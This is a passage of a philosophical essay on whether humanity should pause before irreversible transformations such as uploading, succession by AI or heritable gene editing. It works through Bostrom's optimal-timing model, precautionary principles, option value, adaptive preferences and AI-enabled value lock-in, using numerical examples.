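If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, which leaves a risk of about 19 per cent at launch. If the risk falls by half each year, the best wait is about four years and the remaining risk is about 3 per cent. But if it falls by only 1 per cent each year, the best choice is to launch at once and accept the full 50 per cent, because waiting reduces the danger too slowly to be worth it. The best wait is longest when the risk falls slowly, but still fast enough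 to make waiting worthwhile.

Bostrom prefers to pause once the finished system exists, but this depends on how safety research then proceeds. In his more detailed models, researchers make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly quick progress for perhaps another year, until the easier problems run out. A pause of a given length is therefore worth most at the start of this period. He summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It can be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this stage sooner.

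For uploading, this would mean building a scanner and then pausing before the public could use it. The pause would have to include a small trial, because engineers couldn't learn everything they needed from the machine alone.

### How a pause can go wrong

Even someone who wanted exactly the pause Bostrom's model recommends might not get it. He lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help. Work may move to less scrupulous organisations or into secret military projects. Hardware may keep improving while AI development is suspended, making progress explosive and more dangerous when development resumes. A government strong enough to enforce the pause might also become totalitarian.

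A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a moment. Something similar could happen even with perfectly patient people. If those in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, their successors may prefer to wait again. In the worked example, the risk of a permanent pause would be an extra part of *h* that comes from the delay itself.

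The risk varies with the kind of pause. A company with a technological lead can use some of it for safety work, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent, but it may be too short for anyone to learn much. Bostrom notes that the leading AI developers are at most a few months apart. A worldwide prohibition would give researchers more time and restrain rivals better. But with nobody able to continue the work, humanity would be more likely to abandon the technology forever. This makes it hard to reduce both the danger from rivals and the danger of a permanent ban.

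### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects strongly to Bostrom's paper, pointing out that in some cases its model favours an immediate launch even with a 95 per cent risk of disaster. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to be a thousand. The model mainly counts the length and quality of people's own lives. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but he expects the preferences of grandparents and grandchildren roughly to cancel out, and he considers only people alive today. The calculation leaves out people's desire for humanity to continue after their own death.

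This omission of future generations can greatly change the answer. Suppose we care only about whether humanity gets a good long-term future, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of destroying that future each year. If the AI risk still starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's version, and people should launch at a risk of just under 1 per cent instead of 19. The safety research is equally productive in both cases. The best wait is longer when future generations count because most of the lives at stake lie in the future, and a delay of a few decades does them very little harm.

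Bostrom says that he has left the impersonal perspective for other work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has also told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more complex view. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The accusation seems too harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction early in the paper and repeats it in the conclusion. But a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily infer a recommendation that the argument doesn't support.

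Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient normally decides whether to have the operation, while a launch would risk everybody's life, including that of anyone who had refused. Häggström thinks unanimous agreement would be too much to ask, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. His objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if the launch raised everyone's life expectancy, and it applies equally to a plan to transform all of humanity.

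Other critics note that a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Under Bostrom's simplest calculation, any risk of failure below 97 per cent is acceptable, because failure counts as zero years of life. If failure counted as minus 1,400 good years, the limit would be about 49 per cent. That is still very high, but it shows that the limit depends heavily on how bad we assume failure would be.

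### What a defender of delay has to show

A defender of delay has to show that the option humanity would lose by acting is worth more than the options it would lose by waiting. In the worked example, acting now gives up the quasi-option value of 40. Waiting gives up the early benefit of 10 and, with probability *h*, an opportunity worth 60. Delay is therefore better only if

40 > 10 + 60*h*.

This is the earlier condition that *h* be below 0.5, rewritten so that each side gives the loss from one of the choices. The 40 counts in favour of waiting and the right-hand side in favour of going ahead, so an argument for either choice requires comparing the two.

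The defender can try to reduce *h*. If it is 0.6, waiting costs 46 and is the worse choice. But if spending another 10 on keeping the opportunity open would reduce *h* to 0.2, the total cost would fall to 32 and waiting would be the better choice. The money might pay for laboratories that preserve the necessary skills, or for inspections that make it harder for a rival to go ahead in secret. A pause could also end automatically on a fixed date unless people voted to renew it. That would make an accidental permanent ban less likely, but every rival would also know when to be ready.

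## Precaution when the probabilities are unknown

To compare the options humanity would lose by acting with those it would lose by waiting, we need at least a rough idea of how likely the transformation is to go well and how likely the opportunity is to still be available after waiting. For uploading or succession by AI, there may be no honest way to estimate either probability, yet people would still have to decide.

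A *precautionary principle* calls for protective action against possible grave harm before anyone knows its probability. The demand for such principles came partly from cases like asbestos, where regulators ignored the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease. By the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under *risk*, we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, we know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities. Under *ignorance*, we can't list all the outcomes. Formal precautionary rules usually address uncertainty. Human transformation probably involves some ignorance too, since nobody could list everything a society of uploads might become.

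Official statements of the principle vary greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in the United States and agreed on a stronger version, which calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the dangerous activity. Under the Rio wording, a government could restrict uploading without proof that it was harmful, while the Wingspread wording would arguably require restrictions until the people selling uploads had made the case that uploading was safe.

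### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a much more demanding caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought modern technology had given people the power to change the distant future without the ability to predict it. Because the stakes were so large and the predictions so poor, he wanted people to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

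*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that Jonas thought we had a duty to imagine future disasters and let the thought affect us, because we don't naturally fear what will happen to strangers after our own death. He also believed that people often discover what they value only when they see it threatened. Someone with no theory of what makes us human might still learn something about it by noticing which imagined futures repel them.

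Jonas's rule rests on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction to changes that everybody survives. Turning everyone into contented posthumans could therefore violate it as badly as causing extinction. But the words "as a whole" seem to leave individuals free to take chances with themselves. If a thousand people volunteered to be uploaded, they might not violate the axiom, unless their example was sure to lead everyone else to do the same.

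One objection is that posthuman descendants might not miss what they had lost. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas replied that their failure to protest would be "the gravest accusation", because we might have produced their wishes ourselves. He held that an obligation binds both generations, whatever either wants. He based this obligation on a theory that nature contains purposes. Many philosophers reject that theory, but without something like it, trading away the essence of humanity seems much easier to justify.

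Jonas's rule also differs from the option argument. Guillaume points out in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) that ordinary precautionary measures are provisional, so officials adjust them as science improves. Jonas thought that the uncertainty would never be resolved and that the duty was absolute. If nobody will ever learn more, quasi-option value is zero, and no new knowledge will give a reason to end a delay. Jonas's argument therefore doesn't support a ten-year pause for research, even for someone who shares his fears.

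Vilaça and Lavazza (2022), in *Not Too Risky. How to Take a Reasonable Stance on Human Enhancement*, accuse Jonas of making a "boomerang argument", because if we can't trust our predictions, we have no reason to trust the gloomy ones. They also object to his remark that being wrong may be to an alarmist's credit, since nobody could then hold alarmists to account for a false alarm.

The boomerang objection isn't decisive, because Jonas doesn't have to believe that disaster is the likelier outcome. The size of a possible loss can be a reason to prepare for it whatever its probability, as when a family insures its house without expecting a fire. The objection is more serious if caution affects what people believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harris and Holm's warning that people who always discount evidence of benefits will end up with a distorted picture of the world.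 Scientists could avoid this by reporting the evidence for and against enhancement evenly and leaving the extra caution to decision-makers.

### Choosing the best worst case

A simpler rule in decision theory, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best one achievable in the same circumstances.

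In the worked example, the transformation yields 10 immediately and is later worth either 100 or −100. The comparison below assigns no probabilities to these two outcomes.

| Policy | If the transformation is good | If it is bad | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 110 | −90 | −90 | 90 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Never transform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

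Maximin rules out acting now but gives no reason to prefer waiting to a permanent ban, because neither of those can end below zero. Minimax regret ranks waiting first by a wide margin and the permanent ban last. So waiting can be better than a ban even without any probabilities, but only for people who mind missing a good future.

The difference grows if the research is imperfect. Some chance of −100 would remain however favourable the report, so a strict follower of maximin would never go ahead, and a delay meant to keep the option open would become permanent.

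Maximin can also be absurd in everyday cases. Suppose one choice pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the 15 is 99 per cent certain. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore recommended it only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers don't know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very unreliable estimates.
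2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin excludes could have unacceptable outcomes.

He added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody has to prepare for every disaster they can imagine. Under this condition, even imperfect research can help, because a long series of favourable results might eventually make the worst case too unrealistic to count.

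### Gardiner's conditions applied to uploading and succession

Uploading seems to meet the first condition, because there is no record of past uploads from which to estimate how many were conscious. Succession by AI has no precedent either, and experts who put numbers on its dangers disagree widely. But if people can agree that the chance of success lies between 20 and 80 per cent, that is enough to favour waiting in the worked example without using maximin. A gene edit that only copies a variant millions of people carry fails the condition, because doctors can estimate many of the probabilities.

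It may not matter much if it does. According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the better foundation for precaution is *risk-avoidance*, which means paying more attention to the worse possibilities even when their probabilities are precise. One simple way to do this is to square the chance of the better outcome. If success has a probability of 0.6, it then counts as 0.36, and acting now is worth

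−90 + 0.36 × 200 = −18,

while waiting and learning is worth 36. Such a person would wait unless the chance of success was above about 95 per cent, compared with 90 for someone who uses ordinary averages. Risk-avoidance makes waiting more attractive without requiring anyone to ignore the good outcomes, as maximin does.

The second condition is the most contestable. Someone content with an ordinary human life may care little about living for a thousand years, but a transhumanist cares enormously, so for them the condition fails. Aldred offers one defense, reading the condition as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, a person could agree that posthuman life would be wonderful and still refuse to risk human extinction for it. But Shiller, who thinks the lives of happy successors could justify our extinction, would deny the claim. The condition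 therefore assumes an answer to one of the main questions in dispute, which is whether anything could be worth the loss of humanity as it is.

The condition also works differently for uploading and for succession by AI. People who upload would take the risk and receive the gains themselves, whereas the gains from succession might go entirely to the successors. People who cared only about themselves and their children would then meet the condition easily, because they would have almost nothing to gain above the minimum. Those who gave equal weight to the successors' happiness might not meet it.

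The minimum must also be guaranteed, and staying human guarantees very little. Everyone alive today would still die, and a pandemic or a war might wipe out the species. This also makes the third condition harder to apply. Nearly everybody would find it unacceptable if universal uploading turned out to kill everyone, or if machines with no experiences succeeded us. But if staying as we are could realistically end in extinction too, the worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The condition is easier to apply to a single volunteer, though people already accept the risk of their own death in surgery and mountaineering.

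The possibility that uploads would be unconscious is probably realistic. The philosopher David Resnik argues that a threat can be plausible without seeming likely, for instance because it resembles something familiar. Unconscious uploads would resemble the many machines we already have that calculate without any experience.

So maximin gives people a reason to refuse universal uploading if they think ordinary human life is good enough and safe enough, but hardly any reason if they deny either. Those who do might still want to be careful, and *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, suggests how. It denies that any single formula captures precaution and describes several practices from navigation that it claims match our intuitions better. A ship's captain in fog can slow down rather than stay in port.

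### Sunstein's premium

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should spend extra to keep the ability to prevent it later. He compared this to buying a financial option, and proposed a separate rule for catastrophes.

The worked example shows how large that premium could be. If *p* is the chance of a good outcome, waiting and learning is worth 100*p*. Without the chance to learn, acting now is worth 200*p* − 90 and never acting is worth zero. The most that humanity should give up to wait and learn is 100*p* minus the larger of those two values. That is 20 when *p* is 0.2, rises to 45 when *p* is 0.45, and falls to 10 when *p* is 0.8.

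People who know only that the chance is between 20 and 80 per cent can therefore accept a premium of up to 10 and be sure that it is worthwhile. If they know nothing about the chance, they cannot be sure that any premium is worthwhile, because the chance could be 95 per cent, in which case humanity should act at once. Applying Sunstein's rule thus requires some information about the chance, though less than a full calculation would. Of the precautionary rules, it is also the closest to the option argument, because the premium brings no benefit unless more information arrives later.

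### Agar's wager against uploading

The philosopher Nicholas Agar applied similar reasoning to a single person's decision. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expects people to replace their brains with electronics, which requires computers to be capable of conscious thought. John Searle argued that computers aren't capable of it. He imagined himself in a room, using a rule book written in English to answer notes in Chinese so well that people outside would think he understood the language, although he didn't understand a word. Searle thought computers likewise manipulate symbols without understanding anything.

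Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, assumes that uploading destroys the brain and asks what a person should do while unsure which of them is right. He doesn't try to settle who is.

| Choice | If Kurzweil is right | If Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | You live, with any enhancement that leaves your brain intact, but miss the greater ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid death |
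| Upload | You gain a longer life, freedom from disease and a far greater intellect | You are dead, and a machine with no experiences has replaced you |

Agar models the argument on Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. No payoff is infinite in Agar's version, so the probabilities matter. He argues that because intelligent people disagree, even someone who thinks Kurzweil is right should keep a doubt of about 20 per cent, and that this doubt is enough to make uploading irrational.

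Whether it is enough depends on the payoffs. Let *L* be the value of the life you would have if you declined, *U* the value of a successful upload, and *p* the chance that uploads are conscious. Counting death as zero, uploading is better on average only if

*pU* > *L*.

When *p* is 0.8, a successful upload has to be worth more than 1.25 times the life you would give up. If you could otherwise expect a thousand good years, it would have to be worth more than 1,250 of them. Kurzweil, who expects uploads to become millions of times more intelligent, would say that uploading easily meets this threshold. Agar's conclusion therefore depends on something close to Gardiner's second condition, that the extra gains matter relatively little to someone who already has a good life.

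Neil Levy's reply, *Searle's Wager*, attacks the principle behind the argument. Levy says that "avoid whatever might kill you" can't guide anyone's choices because it covers far too many actions, including crossing a road. A commentary from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, notes that Levy takes no position on whether uploading would be rational. His objection works against Agar's boldest claim, that anyone who isn't certain should refuse. It is much weaker against the version with a 20 per cent doubt, since very few people would cross a road if they had a one-in-five chance of dying.

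The payoffs also change for a patient with a month to live, who gives up almost nothing by uploading. Even a small chance of success might then be worth taking. Agar accepts this but replies that future candidates for uploading probably won't be so close to death. He cites Aubrey de Grey's prediction that medicine will soon let people live for a thousand years in their own bodies.

The wager therefore depends on which technology comes first. If uploading arrives while people still age, a healthy adult might risk 40 years of life for an upload worth 1,400 years, the same figures that Bostrom uses for superintelligence. A 3 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify that risk. Most people would then do best to keep their brains and upload shortly before death, although an accident or dementia might destroy the brain before anyone could scan it. But if only the dying uploaded, humanity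 as a whole would never be at risk, and the healthy could keep waiting for a better theory of consciousness.

### A treaty and three moratoria

Some people have proposed writing this kind of caution into law. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes, which they described as "species-altering" and as a new kind of crime against humanity.

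Their main fear was conflict. Posthumans might see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, while ordinary people might attack first out of fear, so they treated genetic engineering as a possible cause of genocide. They also thought that no scientist or company had the right to make such a change on behalf of the whole species. Neither argument depends much on irreversibility. Genocide would be a horror even if geneticists could later remove every edit, and an unauthorised change would still be unauthorised if it were reversible. Irreversibility adds urgency, because if people discovered the conflict late, they might not be able to merge the two groups again.

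In 2019, the biologist Eric Lander, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and 16 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. A few months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The moratorium would bar all clinical use in every country for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted internationally and had broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody started a pregnancy.

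The proposal is close to a checkpoint, because editing can't go ahead until somebody makes a new decision. It rests partly on the argument that edits could have permanent effects on the species, because they would be so hard to remove from the gene pool. But much of the case concerns safety and public consent. Parents would have reason to avoid an edit that caused cancer even if doctors could remove it from the grandchildren.

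In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other organisations in the field called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They argued mainly that the techniques weren't safe enough and that mistakes could be irreversible. If ten years of research on animals and cells can make editing more accurate, this is a clear case of learning by waiting. It is less clear that waiting would resolve disagreements about designing children.

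None of these calls has legal force by itself. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids heritable changes in the countries that have ratified it. Baylis and three colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. Because the rules differ between countries, a clinic could look for one that has no rule.

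In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared an "explosion of negative phenomenology", in which people copied suffering machines in enormous numbers before anyone understood what they had made. The ban would also delay conscious uploads, but it wouldn't stop engineers from building machines they were confident had no experiences.

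Metzinger's argument is mostly about suffering, which would be bad even if it lasted only a week and had no lasting effects. Irreversibility makes the problem worse, because people might hesitate to switch off conscious machines or might lose track of the copies. He also proposed research into what consciousness and suffering require, and said the results could end the ban before 2050, extend it or make it more precise. His proposal is perhaps the clearest of these about what people would study while they waited, but it doesn't bind any government.

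### When every course is dangerous

The most common objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid every option, including inaction. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that restrictions create dangers too, so a rule against all serious possible harms would forbid the restrictions as well. Environmental regulators face this problem when they consider using microbes to clean up an oil spill. The microbes might spread and do damage, but untreated oil will also spread and do damage.

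In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. One group thinks it would, another thinks the lake will recover by itself, and a third thinks the lake will die in any case. The chemical would certainly harm the animals that drink there. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so doing nothing is the right choice under maximin. But the greatest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so adding it is the right choice under minimax regret. Each rule has defenders who consider it the properly precautionary one.

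The same disagreement could arise over a treaty against human transformation. Its supporters would want to prevent a genocide between posthumans and ordinary people. Its opponents could say that an altered population might be the only one to survive a future plague, or that a body powerful enough to enforce the ban everywhere might become a tyranny. If all of these catastrophes are realistic, someone who refuses to risk any catastrophe can neither support the treaty nor oppose it. Jonas's axiom has the same difficulty, because humanity's existence could be at stake whether or not people transform themselves.

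A defender can avoid the contradiction by weakening the principle. Resnik recommends only reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and a reasonable measure has to be effective and worth its cost. But people then have to compare the dangers on both sides, which brings back much of the judgement that the principle was meant to replace. Irreversibility can sometimes settle the comparison. If people can end a ten-year pause at any time but can't undo the change it prevents, those who fear both equally have a reason to start with the pause. They lose that reason if the pause would also permanently remove options.

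### Buchanan and Powell's case-by-case caution

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reject a general presumption against altering human beings. In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011), they argue that people who defer to nature's wisdom wrongly picture evolution as a master engineer. Natural selection does little to remove harms that appear after people have had their children, and it cannot prepare people for a new disease in advance. Leaving the genome unaltered therefore also carries risks.

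They recommend judging each genetic change by several cautionary considerations. It is safer to alter genes that act late in an embryo's development, because fewer other processes depend on them. A change should keep a trait within the range that people already show, and its effects should be easy to contain. It should preferably be reversible and shouldn't greatly alter the body's form. Before removing a trait that seems bad, researchers should know what else it does. No single consideration is decisive, so an irreversible change might be acceptable if it did well enough on the others.

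An edit that copies a natural variant known to lower cholesterol would keep people within the normal range, and doctors could study those who already carry the variant. The edit would be hard to remove from a large population, but that might be tolerable given how much was known about it. Destructive uploading, if we extend the list beyond genetics, would do badly on almost every point, because it would replace the whole body at once, take people far outside the human range and destroy the original brain. Case-by-case caution could therefore permit the edit and forbid the upload without a general rule against changing humanity.

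The option argument requires irreversibility, but Buchanan and Powell treat reversibility as only one way to limit the damage from a mistake. Their approach fits an individual edit better than a transformation of the whole species. A doctor who knows that an edit is safe has little need to be able to undo it, but nobody could have comparable evidence about a species-wide change in advance.

A series of cautious changes could also add up to a large one. Suppose parents were allowed to raise a child's memory only to the highest level people already reach. If most parents did so, ordinary variation would put some of their children above the old maximum, and the next generation of parents could aim higher. Each edit would stay within the range of its time, but after ten generations that range might include levels of memory no one had ever considered.

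## Whether later decision-makers would use the chance to stop

People can wait, learn that a transformation would be a disaster, and carry it out anyway. In the worked example, waiting is worth 60 because humanity turns down a transformation that it knows would be worth −100. Suppose that after bad news the people in charge stop only with probability *w*, though they always go ahead after good news. Waiting is then worth

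60 − 40(1 − *w*) = 20 + 40*w*,

which is more than the 30 from acting now only if *w* is above 0.25. A warning that nobody acts on is worth no more than research that fails.

Only what later decision-makers would do after bad news matters here. Suppose they would certainly choose well if the transformation were good, but would stop only 20 per cent of the time if it were bad. They would choose well in 68 per cent of cases overall, and using that figure for *w* would put the value of waiting at about 47. The correct figure for *w* is 20 per cent, which puts the value at 28, so humanity should act at once. Critics of option value in the debate about human extinction think real decision-makers may be much like this.

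### Survival as an option

*Longtermists*, who hold that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, have used option value as a reason to prevent human extinction. We can't be sure that humanity's future will be good on balance. But extinction can't be undone, and if we survive, our descendants will know more than we do and can still stop. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (Rozendal, 2019) quotes two versions of this argument. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in 2014 that as long as humanity exists it can choose to go extinct later or, more realistically, to become much less numerous. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims should protect and improve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

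MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed setting aside an era for this purpose. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wants humanity first to reach "existential security", where its long-term potential is safe. It could then begin a "Long Reflection". According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, humanity would use this time to work out what kind of future would be best. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* places this era before any irrevocable decision that shapes civilisation, and transforming everybody would surely be such a decision. Estimates of the era's length start at centuries, and *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

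Earth may stay habitable for several hundred million more years, so a million years of reflection would take up a modest share of the time left. Shiller and someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is could both accept a long reflection, each expecting to win the argument. It would also allow far more time than any moratorium for moral questions that experiments can't answer.

Stocker objects in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity would have to remove the risks of extinction before it took any decision that might lead to a society full of suffering, and that this may not be possible. The measures that make people safe might be hard to undo. For example, a world police force able to find every secret uploading project could also stop people from arguing for uploading. Ord recognises the danger of permanent tyranny, and in *The Precipice* he counts a "world in chains" as a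 loss of humanity's potential, alongside extinction.

A million years of reflection would also span about 40,000 generations, and the values of the people who finished it might have drifted far from ours even if nobody had altered them. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill now argues that the best possible future is a narrow target that humanity could very well miss.

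### Why the worst futures would not correct themselves

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine our descendants' option not to settle other planets if doing so would spread more suffering than happiness. Leaving the decision to them is useful only if they will decide better than we would. They might have better values, understand more about what settling space would be like, or be readier to act on moral reasons. But to hold back, they would have to reach a fairly high standard in all three, and every group capable of launching a spacecraft would have to cooperate.

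Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers. They suppose that the people in charge are equally likely to be good or to be indifferent to what we care about. Separately, there is an even chance that on full reflection we would care mostly about preventing suffering. Not settling space is worth 0, and settling it is worth the following.

| What we would value on reflection | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
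|---|---|---|
| Mostly preventing suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness as well | −5 | 100 |

The average of these four results is −3.75. Good people would decline to settle space in the case where it is worth −10. That result becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option to decline is worth 2.5. If indifferent people also declined whenever the result would be bad, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. More than nine-tenths of that value therefore depends on indifferent people declining, which they won't do.

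Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think the option has some value, and they favour efforts to prevent extinction for other reasons. A later forum essay, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, applies their objection to futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. It argues that people in such a world would probably lack the ability or motivation to reflect together and agree to stop, because a society with both would be unlikely to have become so terrible. The essay quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who says relying on later generations secures good behaviour "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

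Rozendal separates the ability to change course from the motivation to do so. The option has value only if a future humanity has both. A small group of altruists might be able to end a bad future by themselves, but in that case a different small group could end a good one.

A commenter on the forum essay adds that humanity can have an option that an individual does not. Reflection may only help people pursue what they already care about. For example, if machines that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips first spent a long time deciding whether to make them green or blue, this would not reassure anyone else.

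### What remains of the option

In many futures between paradise and dystopia, fairly decent people have made a serious mistake. A society might upload a tenth of its members and then discover that uploads gradually lose their childhood memories. Ordinary people would call off the rest of the programme if they only listened to complaints and wanted to keep their own memories.

Suppose that half of the bad cases in the worked example are like this, and that people would stop in 90 per cent of them. In the other half, a ruthless elite would stop only 10 per cent of the time. Then *w* is 0.5 and waiting is worth 40, so delay is still better than acting now. The critics are right that the option to stop offers little protection against the worst futures, but it can be worth keeping for the middling ones. Gloor himself accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important,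 partly because even careful people may make discoveries that change their view of the dangers.

Stopping a transformation also requires much less of people than MacAskill's version of the argument does. His future humans would have to end or shrink their own species for moral reasons, whereas people who turn down uploading stay as they are. Self-interest may be enough to make them refuse if uploading would harm them, but it won't be if the victims are others, such as copied minds that work without pay for the voters.

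Distrust of later decision-makers can support a binding ban rather than acting now. If the chance of a good outcome is only 40 per cent, acting now is worth −10, and waiting is worth −20 if later decision-makers will go ahead whatever they learn. A ban that binds them is worth 0, so it is the best choice, though it may be very hard to make one that lasts. At the original 60 per cent, the same distrust is a reason to act now.

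### When the altered have the vote

In the debate about extinction, people worry that their descendants may turn out badly for many reasons. A transformation adds another reason, because those who later decide whether to continue it may be products of the change they are judging.

Under the staged plan for uploading, an assembly votes before each new group may upload. If 95 per cent of uploads but only 40 per cent of everyone else would vote to continue, the assembly would vote to continue once uploads made up more than about 18 per cent of the electorate, even though most unaltered people wanted to stop. Uploads could reach that share very quickly if they can copy themselves and every copy has a vote.

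The uploads may be right. They know what their life is like, and the rest of us perhaps can't fully know that without a transformative experience of our own. But something other than good judgment could also explain their enthusiasm.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, wants that people unintentionally adjust to what they can get. In the fable behind the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Elster used the idea against utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people have come to want only what they have, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the society is good.

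Elster distrusted only some of the preferences that change with circumstances, since people also learn from experience. He expected a preference based on learning to survive a return to the old circumstances, while an adaptive one would tend to switch back. He also argued that if people know they are free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't have produced their wish to do it.

Irreversible uploading rules out both of these checks. Nobody can put the uploads back in their bodies to see whether they still prefer being software, and the uploads know they can't leave. They might be better off, but because the change is irreversible, there is no way to get the evidence that would show whether they are or have only adapted to it.

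The problem is harder if someone has deliberately designed what people want. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill expects that under a future dictatorship with very advanced AI, most people would sincerely support their leader because someone would have designed them to. They would stay even if the border were open, so their staying would not show whether the regime was good for them. To judge that, outsiders would need to find out who had chosen these people's wants and why.

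Contentment after a change is better evidence for the change when it could easily have left people unhappy. If uploads can still grieve and complain, but are glad ten years later that they uploaded, that supports the case for uploading.

### Bias among the unaltered

Unaltered people may be no better judges than altered ones. Human beings have never been able to avoid ageing and death, and many have concluded that a limited lifespan gives life its meaning. This could be wisdom, but people also tend to play down the value of what they can't have, so we would expect many to reach this conclusion even if it were wrong. We could find out fairly easily by offering people a safe way to stay young and seeing how many still defended ageing.

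In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect this kind of bias. They suggested asking anyone who thinks it would be bad for people to become more intelligent whether it would be good for people to become less intelligent. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is about right. If they can't, they may simply prefer what they are used to. The risks of making the change could be part of a good explanation, so the option argument passes the test, though the test might weaken many people's confidence that humanity is fine as it is.

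History is a reason to doubt ourselves too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that we and our ancestors would find many of each other's moral views disgusting, yet people in each era tend to find their own values obviously correct.

We can include this bias in the worked example by letting *r* be the chance that decision-makers would refuse a transformation they had learned was good. If a refusal is final, waiting is worth

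60(1 − *r*) − 40(1 − *w*).

In an invented example, enthusiasts never refuse a good transformation but stop a bad one only 10 per cent of the time, so leaving the decision to them is worth 24. Sceptics stop a bad one 90 per cent of the time but refuse a good one 20 per cent of the time, and leaving the decision to them is worth 44. The sceptics could refuse up to 43 per cent of good transformations before acting now became the better choice. Their refusals also lose less value than these figures suggest if they can change their minds later, whereas people who come after the enthusiasts cannot reverse a decision to go ahead.

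### Values that AI could hold in place

Societies have usually changed their minds eventually, if only because the people who ran them died. Advanced AI might end this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in technically possible, with institutions pursuing the same values for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

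An institution has to keep an exact record of what it stands for to last that long, and digital copies make this fairly easy. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given place in the record, most of them will be wrong there only about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001 per cent. The institution could also store whole minds. Officials could then start up a stored mind and ask what it thought about a new technology, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible.

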